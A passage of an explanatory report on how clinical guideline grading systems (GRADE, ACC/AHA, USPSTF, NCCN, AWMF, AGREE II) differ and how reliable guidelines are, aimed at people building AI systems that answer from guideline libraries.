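Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with the pneumonia trials, this time with deaths as the outcome. Steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval of 6 to 52. If the reviewers only want to know whether steroids save any lives, they don't lower the rating, because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. If they want to know whether steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, they do lower it, because the same interval crosses that threshold. At a threshold of 5, they don't.

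Their rules give a stranger result for the older children in the probiotics review. Suppose the reviewers decide that 10 cases of diarrhoea per 1,000 is the smallest difference that matters to families. The estimate of 22 fewer cases exceeds that, so they rate their certainty that the benefit is important. But the interval runs from 53 fewer cases, an important benefit, to 24 more, an important harm, so they would usually lower the rating by two levels. The evidence has already lost one level for bias, so it falls to very low.

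If they instead consider diarrhoea a minor nuisance and set the threshold at 30, the estimate is too small to matter, so they rate their certainty that probiotics make little or no difference. The interval crosses only the threshold for benefit, so they lower the certainty by one level, to low. Two teams could therefore apply the rules correctly to the same four trials, with one reporting that it is very uncertain whether probiotics help and the other that they may make little or no difference.

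### From certainty to a recommendation

After each outcome is rated, the panel sets an overall certainty, usually the lowest rating among the outcomes it considers critical. The choice of critical outcomes can matter as much as the ratings. In the probiotics review, the evidence on side effects was only low certainty. Even for children under five, a panel that considers side effects critical would therefore rate the overall evidence as low, while a panel that considers only diarrhoea critical would rate it as moderate.

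The panel then considers the evidence-to-decision factors. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists three main ones: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most when a panel is advising a whole health system, as WHO's panel on obesity drugs was.

A strong recommendation means that the panel thinks nearly all patients in that situation would want the treatment if they understood it. A conditional one (some bodies call it "weak") means that sensible patients could choose differently, so the doctor should discuss the options with them. Panels should normally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. GRADE allows exceptions in five situations, and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp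 and colleagues, 2023) lists them with examples. For instance, WHO strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for bird flu on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because bird flu kills many patients and there was no good alternative.

For children over five, the evidence seems to support at most a conditional recommendation, which could be for or against probiotics. A course is cheap and usually harmless, which favours trying it, but it may not help, and a sick child already has one medicine to swallow.

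### Why panels using GRADE still disagree

The main criticism of GRADE is that it looks more objective than it is. Two panels can apply it to the same evidence and reach different grades, as the threshold example shows. Reviewers also vary in how many flaws make a trial untrustworthy. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe three teams that set the limit at one, two and three serious flaws respectively, and they consider a limit of three hard to defend.

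*When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) compares the probiotics guidelines of an American and a European society, both of which used GRADE. Both conditionally recommended certain products for premature babies, in whom a severe bowel inflammation is a common danger. The European panel generally rated the evidence as low certainty, while the American panel rated it as moderate to high for some combinations. The American panel cited the size of the effect and a trial in which nearly half the babies on placebo had also picked up the probiotic bacteria, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

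Both arguments are reasons to raise a rating. Randomised trials already start at high, so the arguments could only offset deductions made elsewhere. Reviewers don't often use them that way, but it is hard to call this wrong. The comparison isn't a perfect test of GRADE, because the two panels also had different rules about which trials to include.

GRADE's defenders reply that judgement is unavoidable and that the method makes it visible. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes it as a "reproducible and transparent framework". The claim of transparency is convincing, because anyone who thinks the deduction for imprecision in the probiotics table was too small can find it, change it and see the result. Older schemes often gave a letter grade without showing the reasoning behind it. The claim of reproducibility is weaker, and Preidis and colleagues, who broadly support GRADE, accept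 that it doesn't remove subjectivity.

The reply also depends on readers being able to see how the panel reached its rating. An AI system that reports "low certainty" without the panel's reasons presents a judgement as fact.

### Class and level in cardiology

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) give each recommendation two symbols, a class that rates the advice and a level that rates the evidence.

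Class 1 means the benefit greatly outweighs the risk, and the usual wording is "is recommended". Class 2a is weaker ("is reasonable"), and 2b is weaker still ("may be reasonable"). Class 3 covers advice against a treatment and comes in two kinds, "no benefit" and "harm". Panels may write "should not be performed" for either kind, so the wording doesn't always show which applies.

The levels are A for high-quality evidence, mainly from several randomised trials; B-R for moderate-quality randomised trials; B-NR for good observational studies; C-LD for limited data; and C-EO for expert opinion. Any class can go with any level, and the American Heart Association's *Applying class of recommendation and level of evidence* warns that level C does not make a recommendation weak. Doctors may agree on the answer to a question that is not suited to trials.

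Cardiology panels often make strong recommendations without the highest level of evidence. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* counted 54 American recommendations on cardiac CT. Eighteen were class 1, but only two of the 54 had level A evidence, so at least 16 of the class 1 recommendations had lower-level evidence. In GRADE, a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence is an exception that needs a justification, while in cardiology guidelines, class 1 recommendations with level C evidence are ordinary.

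The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) uses nearly the same symbols as the American system but defines them differently. The *Brazilian guidelines on chronic venous disease* reproduce the ESC definitions and apply them to veins. European level A requires only several randomised trials or a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies), and its definition doesn't mention their quality. A few small, badly run trials could therefore be rated A in Europe, C-LD in America, and low or very low in GRADE. The Brazilian version of class III also groups useless treatments with harmful ones, whereas the American system separates them.

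Readers also can't tell the kind of document from the symbols. The *2020 APHRS/HRS expert consensus statement* on sudden unexplained death uses the ACC/AHA classes even though it is a consensus statement. *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest* mixes two schemes. Its writing group rated the evidence with GRADE but published the recommendations with ACC/AHA labels, which it considered more useful at the bedside.

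Even within one scheme, the meaning of a label can change. The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of the writing committee that must approve a recommendation from more than 51% to more than 75%. A class 1 recommendation from 2027 will therefore have needed more agreement than one from 2020 with the same label.

### The US Task Force's letters

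The US Preventive Services Task Force assigns a single letter grade based on how certain it is about the net benefit (the benefit minus the harm) and how large that net benefit is.

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | None, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force recommends services graded A or B. It advises doctors to offer C services selectively and advises against D services. An I means that the evidence is insufficient to judge the service, so it does not rank below a D.

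A reader who sees only the letter can't tell how large the panel judged the benefit to be or how certain it was. A grade of B may mean a moderate benefit that the panel is sure of, or a substantial benefit that it is less sure of. A grade of D requires at least moderate certainty, so the evidence behind it can be as good as the evidence behind a B.

### NCCN categories and AWMF classes

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) combines evidence with the panel's agreement.

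- Category 1: high-level evidence, and at least 85% of the panel agree that the treatment is appropriate.
- Category 2A: lower-level evidence, with the same 85% agreement.
- Category 2B: lower-level evidence, with agreement from at least half the panel but less than 85%.
- Category 3: any level of evidence, with major disagreement.

Category 2A is the most common NCCN category and the default for recommendations not marked otherwise. Categories 2A and 2B rest on the same level of evidence and differ only in the panel's vote. On a panel of 40, 34 votes make a treatment 2A and 33 make it 2B. Medicare accepts categories 1 and 2A as support for paying for an unlicensed use of a cancer drug and counts category 3 against it, so a single vote can affect a patient's bill.

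Germany's AWMF classifies whole guidelines by how they were developed. An S1 guideline contains advice that a group of experts agreed on informally. For an S2k, a panel representing the relevant specialties and patients reaches agreement by a formal procedure (the "k" is for *Konsens*). For an S2e, the developers search for and assess the evidence systematically. An S3 guideline needs the representative panel, the formal procedure and the systematic review.

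S3 describes how the panel worked and does not grade individual recommendations. An S3 guideline may well include some that rest on expert opinion because the search found no studies. Recommendations in German guidelines can have their own grades, often A for "shall", B for "should" and 0 for "can", with a separate note of how much of the panel agreed.

The letter A therefore has at least three meanings in an AI system's library. In cardiology guidelines it describes the evidence, in many German guidelines it describes the strength of the recommendation, and in the Task Force's scheme it describes both the certainty and the size of the benefit.

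| Symbol | Attached to | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE high to very low | An outcome, then the evidence overall | Evidence |
| GRADE strong or conditional | A recommendation | Advice |
| ACC/AHA class 1 to 3 | A recommendation | Advice |
| ACC/AHA level A to C-EO | A recommendation | Evidence |
| Task Force A to D | A recommendation | Certainty and size of net benefit, and so the advice |
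| Task Force I | A question | Lack of evidence |
| NCCN category 1 to 3 | A recommendation | Evidence and agreement |
| AWMF S1 to S3 | A whole guideline | Method |
| German A, B, 0 | A recommendation | Advice |

### One scan, two labels

Lung cancer screening shows why grades can't be converted exactly from one system to another. In 2021 the Task Force recommended yearly low-dose CT scans for people aged 50 to 80 who had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. It graded this recommendation B, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit.

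The American College of Chest Physicians, which uses GRADE, published its own guideline the same year and split this group in two. It made a strong recommendation to offer the scan to people aged 55 to 77 with at least 30 pack-years, and a weak recommendation to offer it to the rest of the Task Force's group. It rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate in both cases.

Both bodies advise offering the scan to a 52-year-old woman who has smoked a pack a day for 25 years, and both are moderately certain, but one grades the recommendation B and the other grades it "weak". For a 60-year-old with 35 pack-years, the grades are B and "strong". A B can therefore correspond to either a weak or a strong GRADE recommendation in the same guideline.

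Converting in the other direction is no easier. The Task Force grade closest to a weak recommendation is C, since both leave room for the patient's preferences. But a C would imply that the benefit is small, which the chest physicians did not conclude. It would also suggest that insurers don't have to pay for the scan, when most must because the Task Force gave it a B.

Labels for evidence don't match up either. In 2019 the ACC/AHA gave statins a class 1, level A recommendation for people at intermediate risk of heart disease and stroke, to be prescribed after a discussion between doctor and patient. In 2022 the Task Force gave statins a B for an overlapping group and reported moderate certainty. A 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a 12% ten-year risk falls under both. The two labels don't contradict each other, because level A describes the trials of the drug, while the Task Force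 was rating its certainty about the net benefit of prescribing statins to this whole population.

### What goes wrong with a single score

Developers understandably want one scale, because a search program has to rank its results and a number is much easier to sort than nine kinds of symbol. Researchers who compare guidelines from several bodies have the same difficulty.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) shows how such a conversion can go wrong. To build a common scale, the researchers counted the Task Force's A as high, B as moderate, C as low, and both D and I as very low. A D, which recommends against a service and requires at least moderate certainty, therefore got the same value as an I, which means the evidence is insufficient to make a recommendation. This could be defended if the score measured support for offering the service.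 But the researchers also included findings from a sister panel that assesses community health programmes, and scored its strong recommendations against something as high, so recommendations against something fall at opposite ends of the scale depending on the panel.

That conversion did limited damage in a study, but it could do serious harm in a system that answers patients. In 2022 the Task Force gave a D to starting daily aspirin at 60 or older to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, because it had concluded with moderate certainty that there was no net benefit. If a developer uses the same scale and sets the search program to ignore very low certainty evidence, the program will discard this advice. A 67-year-old who asks about aspirin might then get an answer from an older document that favours it.

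Losing the direction of a recommendation is the most dangerous effect of reducing it to a single score, but the score also hides the difference between weak advice on good evidence and firm advice on poor evidence, because both get middling scores. WHO's recommendation on obesity drugs (conditional, moderate certainty) could get the same number as a class 1 cardiology recommendation based on expert opinion. A doctor should discuss cost and long-term use with the patient in the first case, and follow the panel's advice while watching for new trials in the second.

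With NCCN's categories, the score would count panel votes as evidence. A treatment that moved from 2B to 2A because a few panel members changed their minds would appear to have better studies behind it. With AWMF's classes, the score would rate every statement in the document by how the guideline was developed, including statements that rest on opinion alone.

Some conversions between labels are harmless. "Weak", "conditional" and "discretionary" are alternative names for the same GRADE strength, and "quality of evidence" is an older name for certainty. A program can also safely record whether a recommendation is for or against something if it uses the grade's definition and not just the letter's place in the alphabet. But it is generally safer to keep each label as the issuer wrote it, along with the scheme's name and edition, much as Zhao and colleagues did with certainty and strength.

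Some of those fields should be left blank. AWMF's rules don't provide for evidence grades in S2k guidelines, because those guidelines aren't based on a systematic review. A program that requires an evidence grade for every recommendation will have to invent grades for them.

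## How reliable published guidelines and consensus statements are

A grade records a panel's conclusion, so to trust it a reader also needs to know whether the panel searched the evidence properly, gave advice that matched what it found, and has reviewed the question since. Researchers have checked all of this, usually by scoring guidelines and consensus statements against a checklist, and some well-known issuers did worse than their reputations suggest.

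### Scoring a guideline with AGREE II

The standard checklist for appraising guidelines is AGREE II (*Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II*, AGREE Next Steps Consortium, 2009), which has 23 items in six domains.

| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | The aim, the health questions and the patients covered |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The relevant professions on the panel, patients' views, intended users |
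| Rigour of development | 8 | How the panel found, judged and used evidence; external review; a plan for updating |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific recommendations that are easy to find |
| Applicability | 4 | Barriers, practical tools, costs and ways to audit care |
| Editorial independence | 2 | The funder's influence and panel members' competing interests |

At least two people, and preferably four, score every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The domain score is a percentage showing where their combined total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals. In the manual's example, four appraisers' totals for the three items on scope are 17, 19, 9 and 8, which add up to 53. The lowest possible total is 12 and the highest is 84, so the score is (53 − 12) ÷ (84 − 12), or 57%.

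The example also shows how much a score can depend on the choice of appraisers. The first two alone would have given this guideline 83%, and the other two 31%. Real appraisers can disagree as badly. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026), a team at Sichuan University scored 227 rehabilitation guidelines in English and Chinese. Despite training, the four appraisers' agreement ranged from none to moderate across domains. They then wrote a workbook with examples of high, low and very low performance on each item and scored the guidelines again. Agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

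The Consortium sets no pass mark. The AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* also advises against combining the six scores into one, because users care about different domains. Researchers often set a pass mark anyway. The Sichuan team called a guideline "high quality" if it reached 60% in the five domains other than applicability, where the average was 36%.

AGREE II does not assess whether a guideline's advice is right. Its scores also depend heavily on reporting. Appraisers give an item a 1 when they find no relevant information, so a panel that searched well but didn't describe its search scores the same as one that never searched. The score also doesn't fall as a guideline gets older. One item covers whether the panel has a procedure for updating, but none covers whether anybody followed it.

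A developer might want an AI model to score a whole library this way. In *From Manual to Machine*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o appraise 54 guidelines and consensus statements on day surgery, and it scored them significantly higher than the human appraisers did. With the Sichuan team's workbook, two other models came closer to the human scores, with agreement of about 0.7, and one of them took half as long as a person. All three models are now old, but it is worth checking whether newer ones also score generously.

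### Strong advice on weak evidence

A discordant recommendation is a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence. In the five situations where GRADE allows this, a panel can be fairly sure what patients would choose without knowing exactly how well a treatment works.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The illness threatens life and the treatment may help | Amphotericin, a toxic antifungal drug, for a fungal infection that has spread through the body | For |
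| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Against |
| Two treatments seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics, instead of radiotherapy or stomach removal, for a lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria | For the safer one |
| Two options almost certainly work equally well, and one may be riskier | Newer anticoagulant pills during pregnancy | Against the riskier one |
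| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, which it might help to spread | Against |

*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,528 recommendations from American heart and cancer guidelines issued by the ACC/AHA and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Both issuers label each recommendation as evidence based or consensus based. Because panels generally turn to consensus when the evidence is thin, the study compared only the 908 recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence. It counted how many of these were strong, and how many of the strong ones fell outside the five situations in which GRADE accepts a strong recommendation on such evidence.

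| Issuer and approach | Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Strong | Strong and outside the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, consensus based | 200 | 58% | 56% |
| ACC/AHA, evidence based | 304 | 38% | 31% |
| ASCO, consensus based | 292 | 32% | 25% |
| ASCO, evidence based | 112 | 27% | 9% |

After allowing for similarity among recommendations from the same panel, the researchers found that the odds of a strong recommendation outside the five situations were 2.6 times as high under the consensus approach as under the evidence-based approach at the ACC/AHA, and 5.1 times as high at ASCO. The ASCO figure is very uncertain (interval 1.6 to 16) because only ten of ASCO's evidence-based recommendations fell into this group. In cardiology, 113 of the 115 strong consensus recommendations favoured doing something.

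These numbers probably overstate the problem. One of the researchers' examples of an unjustified strong recommendation is that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risks before heart valve surgery and discuss them. Patients are unlikely to object to this, and no one is likely to run a trial of it. GRADE has a separate, ungraded category for such advice, the "good practice statement", but the researchers did not check whether any of the discordant recommendations belonged in it. They also judged two societies by GRADE's rules, which neither society follows, and one of the researchers, Gordon Guyatt, co-chairs the GRADE working group.

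Their concern still seems right for drugs and operations. A busy doctor takes a strong recommendation to mean that there is little to discuss. If the evidence is weak, the patient may get a treatment they would have declined had they known that.

National guidelines that use GRADE also often make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. Chong and colleagues examined 202 recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines. Of these, 151 were strong, and 96 of the strong ones were discordant, including 18 with no studies behind them. The researchers could fit about seven in ten of the other 78 into one of the five situations, most often the life-threatening one, because half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies. Most of the rest were about local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. None of the panels stated in their guidelines which situation applied,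 so a reader or an AI system that sees "strong, very low certainty" has to guess whether the panel had a good reason.

The widest gap appears in Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*. They compared 88 Chinese guidelines on traditional medicine with 45 guidelines developed by the GRADE Working Group or its co-chairs. The researchers could justify only 19 of the 504 discordant recommendations in the traditional medicine guidelines, compared with 91 of 104 in the other group.

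The comparison holds the traditional medicine panels to a high standard, because few guidelines would match those written by GRADE's own designers. Half of the 262 guidelines the sample was drawn from did not use GRADE, so the researchers converted other scales by position, counting the top level as high certainty, the next as moderate, and so on. Such conversions can mislead, as the lung cancer and aspirin examples showed.

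Another finding depends much less on conversion. Only two of 2,094 graded recommendations on traditional medicine advised against a treatment, compared with 191 of 864 in the other group. An AI system that answers from these documents will find many treatments to suggest but almost no recommendations against any.

### The quality of consensus statements

Chinese researchers have their own appraisal tool, STAR (Scientific, Transparent and Applicable Rankings), which scores a document out of 100 on 39 items. *Evaluation and Ranking for Scientific, Transparent and Applicable of Chinese Geriatrics Guidelines* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports STAR scores for 30 Chinese documents from 2023 on the care of older people. The ten guidelines averaged 35.5 points and the 20 consensus statements averaged 26.2.

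The difference came largely from how the panels handled evidence. The guidelines earned 90% of the available points for describing how they graded evidence, against 7.5% for the consensus statements, and 75% against 17.5% for stating the strength of each recommendation. But the guidelines earned only 30% of the points for describing a systematic search, which the Institute of Medicine's definition of a guideline requires. Many Chinese documents with "guideline" in the title would therefore not count as guidelines under that definition, at least as published. (No authors sent the raters any supporting material, so some panels may have done more than they reported.)

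The scores also overlap widely, with guidelines ranging from 16.1 to 55.7 and consensus statements from 9.4 to 48.5. In the same field a year earlier, consensus statements had the higher average, 30.2 against 24.5. *Scientific, transparent and applicable rankings of Chinese pathological guidelines and consensus* (2024) reports a score of 21.8 for the only pathology guideline of 2022 and an average of 27.9 for 17 consensus statements. Across all specialties that year, guidelines averaged 43.4 and consensus statements 28.3, so guidelines score higher in large groups, but a document's type is a poor guide to its individual score.

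The 30 geriatric documents included a guideline from Shandong and consensus statements from Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Li and colleagues did not compare provincial documents with national ones, so their results don't show whether provincial documents are weaker.

Some consensus panels follow a formal procedure, most often the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. Using a formal procedure doesn't guarantee a careful process. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* rated the reliability of 86 Delphi papers on ear, nose and throat medicine as good for 9, fair for 65 and poor for 12.

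A consensus statement's quality rating can depend on the checklist used. *Strategies to improve adherence to exercise-based phase II cardiac rehabilitation* assessed six consensus statements with a six-question checklist for expert opinion, which covers points such as whether the source has standing in the field and whether it refers to the literature. All six statements met every criterion. The checklist doesn't require a systematic search, so the same statements might well score poorly on AGREE II's rigour domain. A "high quality" label in a library therefore tells readers very little unless the library also names the tool.

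### Conflicts of interest

*Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* summarises 37 studies of 14,764 guideline authors, 45% of whom had at least one conflict of interest. The share in individual studies ranged from 6% to 100%. In the ten studies with data on undisclosed conflicts, 32% of authors had received industry payments they did not declare.

Companies also fund the organisations that write guidelines. Drug companies gave Japan's 15 most influential internal medicine societies $86.2 million between 2017 and 2021, according to *Cross‐Sectional Analysis of Research and Non‐Research Payments From the Medical Device Industry*. Four companies that sell psoriasis drugs paid for the *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America*. The panel reports that the companies had no influence on its content, and a central review of members'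 interests led to no restrictions on anyone's part in the decisions.

Showing that this money changes the advice is much harder. *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, a commentary on payments to surgeons, points to an association between financial conflicts and what guidelines recommend. It also notes that nobody knows how well measures such as conflict-of-interest rules work. An association could arise because companies hire experts who already favour their products. Money also can't be the only cause of overconfident advice, since the ACC/AHA accept no commercial support for their joint guidelines but had the highest rates of discordant recommendations in Yao and colleagues' comparison.

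Even when a guideline panel has no conflicts of interest, the trials it relies on may have been led by researchers who do. In a study of 132 trials, those whose lead researcher had a financial tie to a drug company had 3.57 times the odds of a positive result.

A panel that lists its members' payments looks worse than one that discloses nothing, so conflict-of-interest declarations need careful reading. The Chinese geriatric guidelines earned only a quarter of the points for disclosing conflicts. If a declaration is missing, an AI system should treat the panel's conflicts as unknown, and consider that worse than a declared interest that the panel managed.

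### How guidelines age

Even careful guidelines go out of date. In 2017 NICE told surgeons not to offer multifocal lenses, which are meant to give both near and distance vision, to people having cataract surgery. When Lin and colleagues revisited the question for their 2026 paper, they found 27 eligible studies, at least 23 of them newer than NICE's search. They asked 15 eye specialists to rate the old recommendation alongside two updated ones, without saying where each came from. Only two of the 15 agreed with the 2017 advice.

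That advice had stood for about nine years. "Living" guidelines, such as WHO's on obesity drugs, are meant to prevent such long gaps. The panel stays in place, its staff keep searching for new studies, and it revises single recommendations when the evidence changes, without redoing the whole document. This takes permanent staff and money, and it is still rare. Gao and colleagues counted one living guideline among the 45 from GRADE's developers and none among the 262 on traditional medicine. An AI system's saved copy of a living guideline may also be superseded within months while the title stays the same.

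Lin and colleagues built GUIDE, an AI system meant to make updating guidelines easy enough to do often. AI agents search for studies, screen them, extract the data, rate the evidence and draft a recommendation. Two agents do much of this work in parallel, and a checking program sends their disagreements to a human expert. Experts also set the question at the start and decide the final recommendation.

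The researchers first tested GUIDE on 12 review questions from NICE's eye guidelines, with NICE's own work as the answer key. With experts involved, it found 89% of the studies NICE had included, and 92% of GUIDE's recommendations agreed with NICE's. When the researchers removed the experts and the checks, it found 80% of the studies, and the share of recommendations that matched NICE's exactly fell from 83% to 50%. The unsupervised system used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. It wrongly took the word "sealed" in a trial report as proof that the trial's researchers had concealed which treatment each patient would get next, whereas the experts noticed that the report left out the necessary details.

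The checking program flags only disagreements between the two agents, so it gives no alert when both overlook a number. Such omissions affected 2% of the extracted data on the eye questions and 19% in a further 20 datasets from four other specialties, although 90% of the final recommendations still agreed with NICE's.

A model may also have seen NICE's answers in training. The researchers therefore tested GUIDE on six questions for which NICE published recommendations after the model's knowledge cutoff, and all six of GUIDE's recommendations matched NICE's in direction. This is reassuring, though the sample is small.

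In the live cataract test, one group updated the recommendation with GUIDE and another without it. Both replaced "do not offer" with advice to consider the newer lenses. The update took 192 minutes with GUIDE, including 65 minutes of experts' time, and 23 days without it. The 15 specialists on the panel rated the two versions similarly (3.73 and 3.87 out of 5), but a panel that small could have detected only a large difference.

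The comparison of times somewhat overstates GUIDE's advantage, because 23 days is calendar time. The human group recorded 138 hours of work on screening, extraction and rating, still far more than GUIDE needed. An eight-member committee then deliberated for three days, while GUIDE's panel consisted of two human specialists and several AI agents, including a "virtual patient". Reading and tabulating studies faster is a clear gain. Replacing the patients and health service managers on a panel with simulated ones is a much bigger step, and agreement among eye specialists is little evidence of whether it is a good one. GUIDE also left costs out of the outcomes to consider until the experts added them.

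### What the type and issuer predict

On average, panels writing consensus statements report less about their evidence than panels writing evidence-based guidelines, and they make more strong recommendations that the evidence doesn't support. But the issuer can matter more than the type of document. Among the recommendations based on weak evidence in Yao and colleagues' data, 25% of those in ASCO's consensus statements were strong without a reason that GRADE accepts, compared with 31% of those in the ACC/AHA's evidence-based guidelines.

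The issuer's authority is no better a guide to reliability. Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies of recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence. At WHO, 53% of these recommendations were strong, and 24% were strong without an accepted reason. The figures were 47% and 13% for the Endocrine Society, an American specialist body, and 8% and 3% for UpToDate, which nobody is legally required to follow. Different reviewers made these judgements. The WHO guidelines date from 2007 to 2012, so its current ones may be better. WHO's panels may also have had reasons unrelated to evidence for making strong recommendations. Chong and colleagues note that some panels worry that conditional recommendations will be ignored, or want to meet the needs of health ministries.

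Particular steps in a guideline's development may be more informative than the name of its issuer. In the Sichuan team's analysis, guidelines that had gone through external review had about 20 times the odds of being high quality, with an interval from about 5 to 89. Panels that seek outside reviewers probably take more care in other ways too. Even so, an AI developer can check most documents for external review, a described search and the date the search ended. Of these, a reader could have spotted the problem with NICE's advice on cataract lenses only from the search date.

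## Why guidelines on the same question disagree

Two panels can search the evidence carefully, grade it by the same method and still give opposite advice. Sometimes one of them made a mistake, but panels also disagree because they answered slightly different questions, weighed outcomes differently, or work in countries with different diseases and budgets. An AI system that finds conflicting guidelines needs to identify the cause, because better trials can settle only some of these disagreements.

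### Checking that two recommendations really conflict

Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues coordinated WHO's 2020 guideline on chest scans for COVID-19. In *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* (2023), they developed a way to compare its seven recommendations with what other organisations had advised in the first months of the pandemic.

They collected every recommendation that appeared to address the same question as one of WHO's, and found 89 in 22 guidelines. The guidelines rarely stated the population, intervention and comparison, so two reviewers wrote these out for each recommendation, adding the setting and purpose where it gave them. They then compared each element with WHO's. An element could match entirely, match partly (if one version was broader or narrower than the other) or not match. They excluded a pair if even one element didn't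 match.

This removed 45 of the 89. Only one of the other 44 matched WHO's question entirely. In a typical partial match, WHO's recommendation covered chest imaging of any kind for people with suspected infection and no symptoms, while the other guideline covered only CT scans, for people with mild symptoms or none. Both look like advice on whether to scan people who aren't really ill, but only the second applies to somebody with a slight cough.

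The researchers then compared the direction and strength of the 44 matching recommendations with WHO's. Eight agreed on both, 28 agreed on direction but differed in strength, and eight differed in direction. The researchers describe agreement as relatively low, which is fair if agreement has to include strength. For a patient deciding whether to have a scan, it is more useful to know that 36 of the 44 agreed with WHO on direction. The comparison of strength is also less reliable, because only one of the 44 had a stated strength. The researchers inferred the rest from the wording, counting "should" and "recommend" as strong and "consider" and "advised" as conditional, though a society that wrote "advised" may well have meant a strong recommendation.

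The last step is to look for the reason for the difference. One guideline may cover a narrower group of patients who benefit more. Otherwise, the panels should have differed on the evidence-to-decision factors, by considering different factors, using different evidence on the same factor, or judging the same evidence differently. Yaacoub and colleagues could not complete this step for any pair, because the panels hadn't published their reasoning in the guidelines. The guidelines' median overall score on AGREE II was 21%. They were written in a hurry in early 2020 and are probably close to the worst case, but the result shows that a comparison depends heavily on what panels publish.

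Comparing recommendations without first checking how closely their patients and treatments match can make guidelines seem to disagree more than they do. Yaacoub and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of eight guidelines on high blood pressure, in which 41% of 68 recommendations were inconsistent in direction. That comparison did not include a check of how closely the patients and treatments matched, so some of the 41% may be answers to different questions.

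### Fact, value and circumstance

If the questions do match, the remaining disagreement may be about facts, values or circumstances. Better evidence could in principle settle a disagreement about what a treatment does, but not one about how much an outcome matters. When circumstances differ, each panel may be right for its own jurisdiction.

| Cause | Example | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
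| Different patients, treatments or comparisons | Chest scans for people with no symptoms, or with mild ones | Often none |
| Different search dates | NICE's 2017 advice on cataract lenses and its 2026 updates | Fact, and the newer search is usually the better guide |
| Different readings of the same trials | Certainty ratings for probiotics in premature babies | Fact, with a lot of judgement where trials are poor |
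| Different weights on benefit and harm | A panel that especially fears bleeding | Value |
| Different costs or disease rates | WHO and NICE on tirzepatide | Circumstance, plus a value judgement about what is worth paying for |
| The panel's interests | Company payments, or a career spent on the treatment | Can influence any of the others |

Real cases often fit more than one of these rows. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, compare osteoporosis guidelines from the United States and from German-speaking countries, both of which aim to find people at high risk of a fracture. The American guideline combines bone density with a calculator of about ten variables, while the other uses a tool with about 50 variables on top of bone density, sex and age. The same woman could therefore count as high risk in Vienna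 but not in Boston. Bui and colleagues take this as a sign that guidelines reflect social conditions and preferences as well as evidence. That is probably true in general, but the example only shows that the tools differ. Researchers could test which tool predicts fractures better in a given country.

### An invented calculation

A simple rule shows how the causes interact. Suppose a drug prevents strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding, and a panel recommends it if

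baseline risk × relative risk reduction > harm rate × weight given to a harm.

The weight a panel gives to a serious bleed is the number of strokes it considers equally bad. In this invented example, 10% of patients would have a stroke without the drug, the drug cuts this by a quarter, and 2% of patients who take it have a serious bleed. Treating 100 patients then prevents 2.5 strokes and causes two bleeds. Panel A considers a bleed as bad as a stroke, so it recommends the drug. Panel B considers a bleed one and a half times as bad, so it counts the two bleeds as three strokes and doesn't recommend the drug.

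| Panel | Baseline risk | Risk reduction | Harm rate | Weight | Benefit against weighted harm, per 100 | Recommends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 2% | 1 | 2.5 against 2.0 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 25% | 2% | 1.5 | 2.5 against 3.0 | No |
| C | 6% | 25% | 2% | 1 | 1.5 against 2.0 | No |
| D | 10% | 15% | 2% | 1 | 1.5 against 2.0 | No |

Panel C has the same values as Panel A and reads the trials the same way, but strokes are rarer in its country. Panel D left out some trials that Panel A trusted and estimated a smaller effect. A reader who sees only "not recommended" can't tell whether a panel objected because of values (B), circumstances (C) or facts (D), but the right response depends on the reason. A patient who fears a stroke more than a bleed has good reason not to follow Panel B's advice, and a patient who moves to Panel A's country can ignore Panel C's. Whether to follow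 Panel D's advice depends on whether it was right to leave out those trials.

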